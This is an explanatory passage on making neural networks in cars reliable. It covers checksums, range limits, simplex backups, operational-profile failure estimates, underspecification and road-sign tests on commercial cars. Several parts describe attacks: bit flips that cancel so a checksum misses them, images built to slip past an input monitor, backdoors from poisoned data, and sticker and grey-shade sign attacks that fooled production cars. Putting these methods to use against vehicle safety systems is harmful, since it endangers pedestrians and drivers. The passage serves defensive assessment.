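For example, suppose the weights are 2 and 1 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second. The inputs 5 and 6 then give the outputs 16 and 39, which add up to 55. The column sums of the weights are 5 and 5, and multiplying them by the inputs gives the same total, 5 × 5 + 5 × 6 = 55. If a fault changes the 39 to 47, the outputs add up to 63 and the totals no longer match.

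For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the checksum adds 1,000 multiplications to a million. The running time can increase by more than this 0.1%, because some layers spend most of their time on arithmetic and others on fetching data from memory. In *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs*, Kosaian and Rashmi (2021) chose the most efficient checksum scheme for each layer, which cut the extra running time by a factor of 1.09 to 5.3.

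If the developer calculates the column sums before the car leaves the factory, the check also catches weights that change in memory later. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip may still get past it by adding 64 to one weight and subtracting 64 from another in the same column. A second checksum that gives each row a different multiplier would catch that pair, and it can also locate a single error.

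Rounding limits what checksums can detect. Sums of 8-bit integers are exact, so any mismatch means an error. But language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only seven fraction bits. If 1,000 outputs lie between 1 and 2, rounding shifts each by up to 0.004 and typically shifts their total by 0.07. To avoid constant false alarms, an engineer might ignore mismatches below 0.4, but would then miss an error of 0.3 in one output. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) examines false alarms and missed errors in this format.

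According to *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026), another obstacle is that the largest matrix products in training run inside chipmakers' closed software, where nobody else can add a check. Small undetected errors matter more in training, where they carry over into later steps, than in a car, where the network tolerates most of them.

### Keeping values within their normal range

Chen and colleagues' method, Ranger, limits the damage from an error without detecting it. The developer runs the network on about a fifth of the training data and records the largest activation in each layer. In use, the chip cuts any larger value down to that maximum, and does so again after pooling. Suppose a layer's activations never exceed 10, and a fault during pooling turns a 2 into 1,026. Without a limit directly after pooling, a next limit of 1,000 would let 1,000 through to the later layers. Applying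 the limit of 10 there cuts the value to 10, an error the later layers can probably absorb.

Chen and colleagues tested Ranger by flipping random single bits in the results of calculations. Averaged over six image classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of flips that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. In Comma.ai's steering network, the share fell from 24.98% to 0.49%. In Nvidia's Dave steering network, it fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%, because the network's last step can turn a small error into a large change in steering angle. Ranger increased the amount of arithmetic by 0.53% on average and did not lower any network's accuracy when there were no faults.

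These results come from ten images per network, all of which the network classified correctly without faults. They also depend on the assumptions that error-correcting memory protects the stored values and that only one fault occurs at a time. For a chip with 5,000 faults per billion hours, the averages for the classifiers imply a drop from 746 FIT to 22 FIT, which is still more than twice the limit for level D. The tests excluded the last layer, where limits do not help, but that layer is small enough to duplicate with little overhead.

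*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to memory, where several flips close together can defeat ordinary error correction. It uses the check bits to protect a short label for the range in which each value lies. If a label no longer matches when the chip reads the memory, the decoder restores the label and substitutes a typical value from that range. With the 16 check bits that GPUs already store for every 256 bits of data, it can repair two wrong labels, even if the faults corrupted 64 bits. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, kept its accuracy under this protection with one bit in a million wrong, whereas a single flip in a critical place could ruin the unprotected model.

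Ko and colleagues also conclude that language models are far more fragile than ResNet-50, because they fail at error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower. Size explains much of that gap. With 16-bit weights, ResNet-50 has about 410 million weight bits and Llama-3.2-1B about 20 billion. ResNet-50 sometimes collapsed at an error rate that flips about four of its weight bits, and usually collapsed at a rate that flips 40. Llama-3.2-1B sometimes collapsed at a rate that flips two, and usually at a rate that flips 20.

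Another way to limit values is to replace ReLU with an activation function that can't exceed 1. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance*, tried this on a driving network similar to the one in their fault-injection study. Bit flips did less harm, but in the compressed version the score that gives rare classes more weight fell from 88.37 to 80.96. The network would perform worse on every journey in exchange for protection against a rare event, so Ranger is the better choice.

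### Hardening only the sensitive parts

Most faults do no harm, so an engineer can save effort by protecting only the parts where faults are harmful. *RAPID-DNN* uses fault injection to find the most sensitive layers, then takes them into account when splitting the network between two kinds of chip. On average across five networks, accuracy with faults present rose by 9.81 percentage points, while delay grew by 2.38% and energy use by 3.34%.

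A network's sensitivity to faults also depends on the image. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, found that the same number of faults barely affected the results for some images but badly affected them for others. They trained a small second network to predict which images and layers need strict checking. This cut computation by 42.12% on average compared with always protecting the same layers, with no loss of accuracy. The predictor was right more than 95% of the time, but an assessor should check which cases it gets wrong. In a car, for example, errors concentrated in dark or foggy scenes could reduce protection when pedestrians are hardest to see.

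### Guarding the input and handing over control

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It also takes roughly 11 times as long as normal training when each attacked image is generated in ten steps, but the finished network runs just as fast.

An input monitor raises an alarm when an image looks unlike the training data or when the network's answer appears uncertain. False alarms are the main difficulty. At 108,000 frames an hour, a monitor that wrongly flags one frame in 10,000 raises about 11 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can also look for an image that causes a wrong answer without raising an alarm.

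In the simplex arrangement, an untrusted network controls the system in normal use, a monitor watches the system's state, and a simple controller takes over when danger is near. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues tested this on a balancing pendulum and a small rover in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), and report that the takeover prevented failures caused by the network. For the pendulum, they calculated the states from which the simple controller could still recover, so the monitor could switch controllers in time. The rover was too complex for that calculation, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles.

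A car braking at 7 metres per second squared from 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, and every tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 metres. The backup must therefore detect an obstacle from well beyond that distance without using the network, for example by radar or lidar. A simple controller may not distinguish a person from an empty box, so it will sometimes brake unnecessarily. Nesti and colleagues also warn that switching repeatedly between controllers can make the vehicle unstable.

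### When two chips make the same mistake

Redundancy works only if the copies fail separately. Two identical chips will nearly always disagree when a random fault hits one of them. But they can also fail together, which engineers call common-cause failure. If fog hides a pedestrian, both chips receive the same image and give the same wrong answer, and if somebody poisoned the training data, both hold the same poisoned weights.

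Suppose that a random fault makes a chip miss the pedestrian in one emergency in a million, and that the image itself fools the network in one in 10,000. A single chip then misses a share of

10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

With two identical chips, where the car brakes if either detects the person, the share is

(10⁻⁶)² + 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.00 × 10⁻⁴

The second chip almost eliminates misses from random faults but reduces the total by only 1%. A third identical chip would add practically nothing.

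Even the hardware term is too optimistic, because chips on the same board may share a power supply and chips of the same design share its flaws. If 10% of the faults affect both chips at once, faults make the pair miss one pedestrian in ten million, 100,000 times as many as if all the faults were independent. Nesti and colleagues' design raises the same concern, because it isolates the network from its backup in software but runs both on one chip.

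Replacing the second copy with a different network, trained on separately collected data, gives more protection. If an image that fools the first network fools the second only half the time, the total falls by about 50%, but unnecessary braking increases. The separate data are essential against poisoning, because if two of three voting networks have learned the same backdoor, they outvote the clean one.

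The table shows what each protection can do about each threat, judging by how it works and by the measurements above.

| Protection | Random hardware faults | Chosen bit flips | Fog and noise | Adversarial inputs | Backdoor from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical chips | Detects | Detects if memories are separate | No | No | No |
| Three identical chips | Corrects | Corrects if only one is hit | No | No | No |
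| Checksums | Detects all but small errors | Detects unless the changes cancel | No | No | No |
| Range limits | Corrects most large errors | Limits some damage | No | No | No |
| Hardening sensitive parts | Covers the chosen parts | Covers some | No | No | No |
| Adversarial training | May increase harm | Little or none | Helps with some kinds | Resists some | No |
| Input monitor | No | No | Detects some | Detects some | Unreliable |
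| Simple backup with its own sensor | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm if the sensor still works | Limits harm | Limits harm |

Only the backup helps against every threat, because it reacts to a dangerous situation whatever the cause. But it has little information about the scene, so it can't replace the network.

### How one protection affects another

Adversarial training appears to make networks less tolerant of hardware faults, but the evidence is thin. In addition to their indirect measure, Duddu and colleagues tested this directly by setting parameters to zero in two networks. As the share of zeroed parameters rose from 50% to 90%, the adversarially trained network lost 26.93% in accuracy and the other lost 1.14%. But they had trained the other network with a penalty on large weights, which itself improves fault tolerance.

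The gap between training and test accuracy, an indirect measure, can be used to compare adversarial training with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 9.26 percentage points after ordinary training and 17.22 after adversarial training with pixel changes of up to 8/255. With changes of up to 2/255 it was 8.19, so by this measure mild adversarial training did no harm.

In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) attacked the inputs and weights of a small digit classifier at the same time. Adversarial training left the network at least as vulnerable to changed weights as ordinary training did. Training with penalties designed for both kinds of change gave clearly better results under the joint attack.

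In their analysis, one method can help with both input errors and weight errors because both grow in the same way as they pass through later layers. Each layer multiplies an error by at most the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one of its neurons. If that sum is 3 in each of three later layers, an error of 0.01 can grow to 0.27, but if it is 1.5, the error can grow only to about 0.03. Smaller weights therefore limit both kinds of error, provided the scores for different classes stay just as far apart.

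Hardware noise can also make adversarial attacks harder. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) ran a CIFAR-10 classifier on a real phase-change chip and tested it with three attacks, two of which use no gradients. Among images that the network classified correctly before the attack, all three attacks succeeded less often on the analog chip than on the digital versions. The chip lost about four percentage points of ordinary accuracy, which left it at 84.31%.

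Those attackers prepared their images on a simulation of the chip. When Lammie and colleagues let the attacker take measurements from the chip itself, the attacks worked better, though not as well as on digital hardware. An image prepared this way suits only one chip, which hinders an attack on a whole fleet. But Lammie and colleagues expect the noise to give less protection as manufacturers make analog chips more precise. A carmaker that relied on it would therefore have to repeat the test for every new generation of chips.

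Noise during training may help too, even if the finished network runs on reliable hardware. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) trained three image classifiers on a GPU whose voltage they had lowered from 1.031 to as little as 0.806 volts. This cut power use by 34% to 39% and caused small random errors in the arithmetic. When run at normal voltage, these networks resisted attacks better than networks trained without the errors, including when both had also received adversarial training. The gain was smaller for the largest network. Omidi and colleagues tested the networks only against PGD, a gradient-based attack, so masked gradients could explain some of the improvement. They also note that attackers can overcome random defences by averaging over the noise.

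Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, helps against random bit flips but not against those chosen by an attacker, as the attack on ResNet-18 showed. Its effect on adversarial examples is less clear. In Lammie and colleagues' tests, a digital version with 4-bit weights resisted attacks better than the floating-point version, but they cite other work in which attacks on such hardware were more effective.

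Pruning gives mixed results as well. In the driving network, it increased the average harm per flip, because fewer unimportant parameters remained. But the pruned ReLU version had only 0.32 million parameters instead of 31 million, so particles would hit its memory about 97 times less often. Total harm would rise only if each flip became more than about 97 times as harmful. Dangarikar and Merkel cite studies that disagree on whether pruning helps or hurts against adversarial examples. They retrained their own digit classifier at each pruning level, and its accuracy under strong attack stayed between 90% and 92% whether they removed none of the weights or 80%.

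### Testing the threats together or separately

Testing each threat separately makes the cause of a failure easier to find. It also lets hardware engineers, who estimate failure rates, and security specialists, who search for the worst case, each use the skills and equipment their work requires. Testing every combination of threats is infeasible, since five threats at five strengths each give 3,125 combinations, even without varying which bits are faulty.

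Tsai and colleagues object that testing one threat at a time can give a false sense of security. Results from Dangarikar and Merkel offer some support for this. The pair tested adversarially trained digit classifiers under attack, with 40% of the remaining weights set to zero, and under both conditions at once. The table gives the accuracy lost in each case, in percentage points, calculated from their five-run averages.

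| Weights pruned | Attack alone | Faults alone | Sum of the two | Attack and faults together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.2 | 27.9 | 35.1 | 37.9 |
| 20% | 6.1 | 17.5 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| 40% | 7.1 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| 60% | 6.1 | 9.3 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 8.7 | 26.0 | 34.7 | 43.5 |

At all five levels of pruning, the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by about 3 to 9 points, so an engineer who added up the results of separate tests would have underestimated the loss each time. The size of the excess is uncertain because the standard deviations across the five runs are as high as 31 points.

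A sensible compromise is to let separate teams look for weaknesses and then run a small combined test on the finished product. That test can leave out unlikely coincidences. For example, if a particle strike corrupts a calculation five times in a million hours and an attacker is active for one hour in a million, the two coincide about five times in 10¹² hours. But a worn chip or a flipped bit in a stored weight affects how the network processes every later image, including foggy and attacked ones, so the test should include those combinations.

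The engineers could test the pedestrian detector on three chips: a new one, one aged by heat, and one with known bit flips in its weights. Each would run the compressed network with all its protections switched on. They would stage emergencies in clear weather, in fog, and under attack by someone who knows the protections. They would then repeat every test on a copy of the network with a planted backdoor, showing it the trigger to see whether the backup system brakes in time.

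This makes 18 combinations. Testing each with 300 emergencies takes 5,400 runs, and if the system misses none, the engineers can put the miss rate at no more than 1% for each combination. Showing that it is no more than one in 10,000 would take 540,000 runs. The smaller test can reveal a protection that fails badly when another threat is present, but it cannot establish the final failure rate.

Published tests of this kind are rare and much simpler. Of the 15 representative earlier works that Dangarikar and Merkel compare, two cover both adversarial robustness and weight faults, and neither also covers pruning. *RAPID-DNN* excludes adversarial inputs and deliberate faults, and Omidi and colleagues exclude attacks on the weights. The studies by Duddu, Tsai, Dangarikar and their colleagues test robustness to attacks together with faulty or altered weights, but they use small images of digits,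 clothes or everyday objects, and none includes real fog or poisoned data.

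## Estimating failures in use from robustness tests

Benchmarks and staged trials score the pedestrian detector separately for each condition, such as fog, low sun or a worn chip. Averaging those scores does not produce a failure rate, because the average weights each condition by its number of test images rather than by how often it occurs on the road.

Software engineers met this problem long before neural networks. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Repairing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years. Repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many, although a test that only counts faults would favour the first repair.

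### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

The missing frequencies come from the operational profile, which gives the share of each kind of input in use. Suppose the detector is used in three kinds of weather.

| Condition | Share of use | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Low sun | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| All | 100% | | 0.38% |

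The expected error rate in use is 0.38%. The measured rate would be about 7% on a benchmark with equal numbers of images from each condition, and 0.1% on one with only clear weather.

If low sun rises to 5% of use and clear weather falls to 86%, the expected error rate becomes 1.18%, about three times as high, even though the network is unchanged. A car that mostly carries commuters at dawn and dusk might have this profile. In an example Zhao gives with real scores, the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions are 90% of the first kind would see about 87% correct answers, and someone with the opposite mix about 59%.

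The equal benchmark is still useful if the engineer reweights it. With 1,000 images per condition, the expected numbers of errors are 1, 10 and 200, and weighting each error rate by its condition's share of use gives 0.38% again. But the clear-weather rate, which applies to 90% of use, then rests on a single error. The test could easily have produced none or three by chance, and the total would then be 0.29% or 0.56%. To make the estimate more precise, the engineer should run most further tests on clear-weather images, even though the network does best on them.

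The shares are also estimates. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) derives them from a usage log with a method suited to short logs, which in effect adds a few imaginary entries that could fall under any condition. If a log of 50 journeys contains no low sun, adding two imaginary journeys puts the expected share of low sun between 0 and 3.8% (2/52). With rain's share held at 9%, the detector's expected error rate could then be between 0.18% and 0.95%.

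### From three conditions to thousands of cells

Three kinds of weather are a crude division, since drizzle and a cloudburst both count as rain. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the inputs into m small cells and calculate

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input, Opᵢ is the probability that this input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate within that cell. λᵢ equals one minus the cell's probabilistic robustness, which is measured against the correct label because a network that labels every picture a dog would otherwise count as perfectly robust.

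The researchers' main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square, given by two numbers between 0 and 1, and has one of two labels, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The researchers divided the square into a 250 × 250 grid of 62,500 cells, basing the cell width of 0.004 on the distances between points with different labels. They estimated how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the collected data, tested the network on random points in every cell, and added up the cells' error rates, weighted by the estimated frequencies. They repeated this with two more artificial datasets and used a shortcut for two image datasets.

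| Data | Cells tested | Error on test set | Unweighted cell average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 170,000 | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

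In the Siemens example, the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average because the network makes most of its errors near the border between the two labels, where inputs are also most common.

The estimate of 0.49% is suspiciously low. If the test points follow the operational profile, as Zhao and colleagues assume, the test error of 1.80% estimates the same probability. They attribute the low cell average to the network's robustness, but a more likely reason is that many cells contain no data. The method labels an empty cell with whatever the network predicts most often there, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell counts as right. Results on the other artificial datasets fit this explanation, because the weighted estimate is about a tenth of the test error when data are sparse and two thirds of it when they are dense.

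The margin of error is also doubtful. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, but its formula gives that figure only if the number listed as the variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is 0.88%.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The first assumption is that inputs occur in the data about as often as they do in use. Developers often collect equal amounts of each class so that the network learns them all, and such data don't show how often each class occurs in use. Zhao and colleagues point out that estimating the profile takes only unlabelled recordings, which a carmaker with a fleet on the road can easily collect. They also suggest updating the profile during use and watching for sudden changes. However, a profile estimated from summer recordings gives almost no weight to snow, so even a very high error rate in snow will barely change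 the sum.

The margin of error is calculated as if the estimates for different cells were independent. They can't be strictly independent, because the shares have to add up to 1, so overestimating one means underestimating another. Errors that push many cells in the same direction are a bigger problem. If 62,500 equally important cells each have an independent error of 10%, the errors largely cancel and the total is off by about 10%/250, or 0.04%. If the labelling rule makes every cell 10% too low, the total is also 10% too low, and the calculated margin of error doesn't include this error.

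The method also needs a single correct label in each cell. It relies on another group's finding that, in several image collections, pictures with different labels differ by more than the small changes that adversarial tests allow. This may not hold for pedestrian detection. A distant person in dark clothes on a dark road may cover only a few pixels and barely differ from the asphalt, so pictures with and without the person can be nearly identical. More data can also reveal closer pairs of pictures with different labels, and the engineer then has to make the cells smaller and start again.

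The method does not scale to large inputs, as its authors acknowledge, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Dividing each value into just two ranges would already give more than 10⁹²⁴ cells.

Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the profile in that smaller space, and tested only the most probable cells. They note that compression makes the profile easier to learn but leaves just as many cells to test, because robustness has to be measured on actual images. For the untested cells, they suggest assuming either that the network is always wrong or that it does as well as in the tested ones. If the tested cells cover 99% of use, the first assumption gives an estimate of at least 1%, which is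 100 times the detector's limit of one miss in 10,000 emergencies. The second assumes that rare conditions are no harder than common ones, which is not true of low sun.

In a later version, Dong and colleagues draw a random sample of the collected images, measure the error rate in a small region around each, and weight each region by its probability. This appears to count frequency twice, since common conditions already supply most of the collected images. If each kind of weather were one region, the weight of low sun would fall from 1% to about 0.01%, and the estimate would fall from 0.38% to 0.11%. A plain average of these error rates over images drawn from use would avoid this.

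Both papers list remaining difficulties, including how to label untested regions and how natural variation is distributed within a cell. They also express doubt that any other method is equally rigorous while assuming less. That may well be true, but it does not make the resulting failure estimate accurate enough for a car.

### Using the estimate in a safety argument

A safety argument links a claim about the whole system to evidence about its parts. Dong and colleagues built one for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. For each signal inside the vehicle, they asked what would happen if it were late, missing or wrong. If the vehicle mislabelled an object, it could plan a bad path and collide with the equipment it was inspecting. They arranged such chains in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of events cause an accident. The estimated misclassification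 rate is an input at the bottom of the tree.

The top of the tree also needs a number. They wanted the vehicle to be as safe as human divers and remote operators, but records of how often people fail at this work are scarce. The number is easier to set for the detector, because road accident statistics are plentiful.

The same work included a small ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs. Adversarial training made its network more robust but reduced its average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81. A developer who looked only at robustness scores would have chosen this less reliable network. The researchers warn that such a large loss of precision can outweigh the gain in robustness.

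Operating logs can strengthen a safety argument, but only if they are detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor fails if it intervenes needlessly or misses a hazard. The assessor considers every starting belief that the earlier evidence allows and adopts the most pessimistic conclusion. If the monitor fails once and the log doesn't record the type of failure, enough further operation without failures restores the assessor's confidence. But if the log shows that the failure was a needless intervention, confidence may never recover, however long the monitor then runs without failing. This is because the assessor can start from the belief that a good monitor fails rarely and only by missing hazards, so a needless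 intervention proves that this monitor is not a good one.

The less detailed log therefore leads to the more optimistic conclusion, even though the assessor used it cautiously. Recovery becomes possible again with separate evidence that even a good monitor occasionally fails in both ways. Recording the type of failure takes work, however, because when a car brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked.

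### Searching for failures that are likely in use

The operational profile can also guide the search for faults to repair. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes looking for altered inputs that are relatively likely to occur in use. The developer would retrain the network on the ones it gets wrong, estimate its reliability again, and repeat until the estimate meets the target.

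*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a working tool. The tool starts with images that are common and that seem easy to make the network misclassify with small changes. It judges how easy by checking how clearly the network's output separates the classes. In tests on five image sets, this quick check had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.79 with measured robustness. The tool then alters the images over many rounds, first to make the network misclassify them and then to make the changes less visible.

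Searching for mistakes at a network's weak spots makes better use of a limited testing budget than attacking random test images. But because the tool deliberately chooses weak spots, the share of searches that find a mistake is not the failure rate in use. To estimate that rate, an engineer would have to reweight the results, as with a benchmark that tests each kind of weather equally, which requires knowing how likely the tool was to choose each input.

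### When fresh data give different results

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested how well benchmark accuracy carries over to new data under almost ideal conditions. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 from the same sources as the originals, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

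The ranking of the networks hardly changed. A benchmark can therefore be useful for comparing networks even if it poorly predicts how often they will fail. Recht and colleagues also considered whether years of tuning on the old test images had inflated the scores. If so, newer networks should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost less than older ones. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

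Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that much of the drop in accuracy between ImageNet and its replication came from how the new images were matched to the old ones. They were matched by the share of people who agreed that a picture showed its label, and errors in measuring that share introduced a bias. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 ± 1.0 percentage points unexplained.

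This correction means the networks had coped with new images better than it first seemed. But it also raises a concern about test sets, because specialists who set out to copy a known collection missed its difficulty by enough to change accuracy by about eight percentage points. A carmaker has a harder task, because its test set has to represent future driving, which nobody can sample in advance.

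### Equal scores, different networks

Even a representative test set can leave important behaviour undetermined. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on data like the training data. Those networks may behave very differently on other data, and which one the developer gets depends on chance.

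Fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers, trained identically except for the random seed that sets the initial weights, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which networks would do better on the corrupted images. A larger network trained on far more data had the same problem, with standard deviations of 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

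A system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina showed a similar effect. The results of ten versions varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two versions gave nearly identical probabilities of disease for images from four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for images from the unfamiliar fifth. If a hospital bought a new type of camera, two networks with the same approval data could therefore start to disagree.

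Recent studies have found the same pattern in other tasks. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six training runs of a speech recogniser had error rates within 0.04 percentage points on familiar recordings but up to 8.57 points apart on another collection. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that the share of inputs with a proof of robustness also depends heavily on the seed, and that more test data is unlikely to solve this. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that such variation increases the evidence needed to claim that one network is better than another.

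Underspecification affects the weighted sum through the λᵢ of conditions that the tests cover poorly. Suppose two detectors have the same error rates in clear weather and rain, but one misses 5% of pedestrians in low sun and the other 35%. Their expected error rates are 0.23% and 0.53%, and a test without low sun cannot distinguish them. The developer therefore has to measure the rare conditions again after any retraining.

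### Adding hardware faults

Hardware faults can enter the same sum because they have measurable rates. Let hᵢ be the probability that a fault is present when an input from cell i arrives, and μᵢ the network's error rate with that fault. The contribution of cell i then changes from Opᵢλᵢ to

Opᵢ × [(1 − hᵢ)λᵢ + hᵢμᵢ]

The value of hᵢ depends on how long a fault lasts as well as how often it occurs. Suppose that harmful flips occur in the stored weights at the level D limit of 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, and that each makes the detector miss every pedestrian. If the car reloads clean weights every ten hours, a harmful flip is present on average 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the time, which is negligible beside an error rate of 0.38%. If the car never reloads them during a working life of 9,500 hours, the average is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly half of the allowed rate of one miss in 10,000 emergencies. Faults that make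 the car brake for no reason must be counted separately, per hour, because they can do harm without an emergency.

Each cell needs its own hᵢ because faults and conditions can be correlated. A slow circuit tends to fail in heat, and a hot windscreen often comes with glare. Multiplying an average fault rate by an average error rate would ignore this correlation. The fault trees that Dong and colleagues describe can include both hardware failures and misclassifications, but the usual calculation also treats the two as independent unless the engineer models the connection.

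### Why attacks have no fixed rate

Attacks have no stable frequency to use as hᵢ. The frequency of fog does not depend on how well the detector handles it, but an attacker who learns that the detector is weak in low sun can wait for low sun. A published attack or a new defence can suddenly change the number of attempts, so past frequencies predict future ones poorly. Zhao and colleagues exclude malicious attacks from their search for likely adversarial examples because attackers' behaviour is hard to model as a distribution over inputs. Zhao also holds that a reliability claim cannot replace a separate security argument.

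The assessor can still calculate how common attacks can be before the detector misses its safety target. If an attack always hides the pedestrian, attacks in one emergency in 10,000 would use up the detector's whole allowance for failures, even if it never failed otherwise. If attacks succeed half the time, the limit is one in 5,000. The security argument then has to include reasons why attacks will stay below the limit, such as outsiders being unable to run programs on the car's computer or alter the training data.

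## Checking the estimate against whole systems and field records

The expected error rate of 0.38% is for a network on its own. In a car, the network works alongside tracking software, other sensors and often a driver, and these can correct its mistakes or make them worse. The car's error rate can therefore be lower or higher than the network's. Road signs are useful for testing this because researchers can alter a sign, drive a commercial car past it and watch the display.

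### Signs that fool a moving car

A camera sees a printed sign from changing distances and angles and in changing light, so a pattern calculated for a single photograph usually stops working on the road. The common remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to look for a change δ that works on average over many random views of the sign. The attacker minimises the average of

ℓ(F(t(x + δ)), target)

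where each t tilts, resizes or brightens the sign x, and the loss ℓ is small when the network F gives the answer the attacker wants.

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, used this method against a production car whose network they could not inspect. They trained their own classifiers on German speed-limit signs and altered signs only in shades of grey, which can pass for wear or sun damage. They showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away, and ran the photographs through a different classifier. About 100 signs fooled that classifier from more than 90% of the viewpoints. The researchers chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove the car past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

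About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. An attack succeeded if the car read the speed limit the attackers had chosen or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute, and failed if the car ignored the sign. The 40% applies only to signs that had passed two rounds of selection, so it greatly overstates how often an altered sign works. But an attacker can select signs in the same way and needs only one that works.

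### Thirty attacks on four cars

Finding out how widespread the weakness is requires testing more than one car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from brands that sell well in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits. One car did both, so there were five functions to attack. The paper does not identify which car gave which result.

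The researchers rebuilt three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to hide a sign. They calculated each sticker pattern on two publicly available detectors, hoping it would also work on the cars. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions give 30 combinations. For each one, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun. Without stickers, the cars recognised every sign.

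| Attack | Success on unfamiliar networks in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The successful attacks included the one with the worst published score but not the one with the best. Only two combinations worked, and both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs.

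The 6.67% is an average over attacks and cars, so it is not the risk for any particular car. Two of the six patterns tried on one car's stop-sign function worked, and no pattern worked on the other four functions. An attacker who knows the model of car would use a pattern that works on it.

Three runs are also very few. If all three succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, and if all three fail, it could be as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues explain that more runs would have taken so long that the light would have changed. The low overall rate is better supported than any single result because it rests on 84 failures in 90 runs, but it applies only to hiding attacks by someone who cannot inspect the car's network.

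### What happens when a car stores a sign

While looking for the cause, the researchers found that some cars keep a sign in memory until they pass it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the hidden sign in every trial. Tracking software typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

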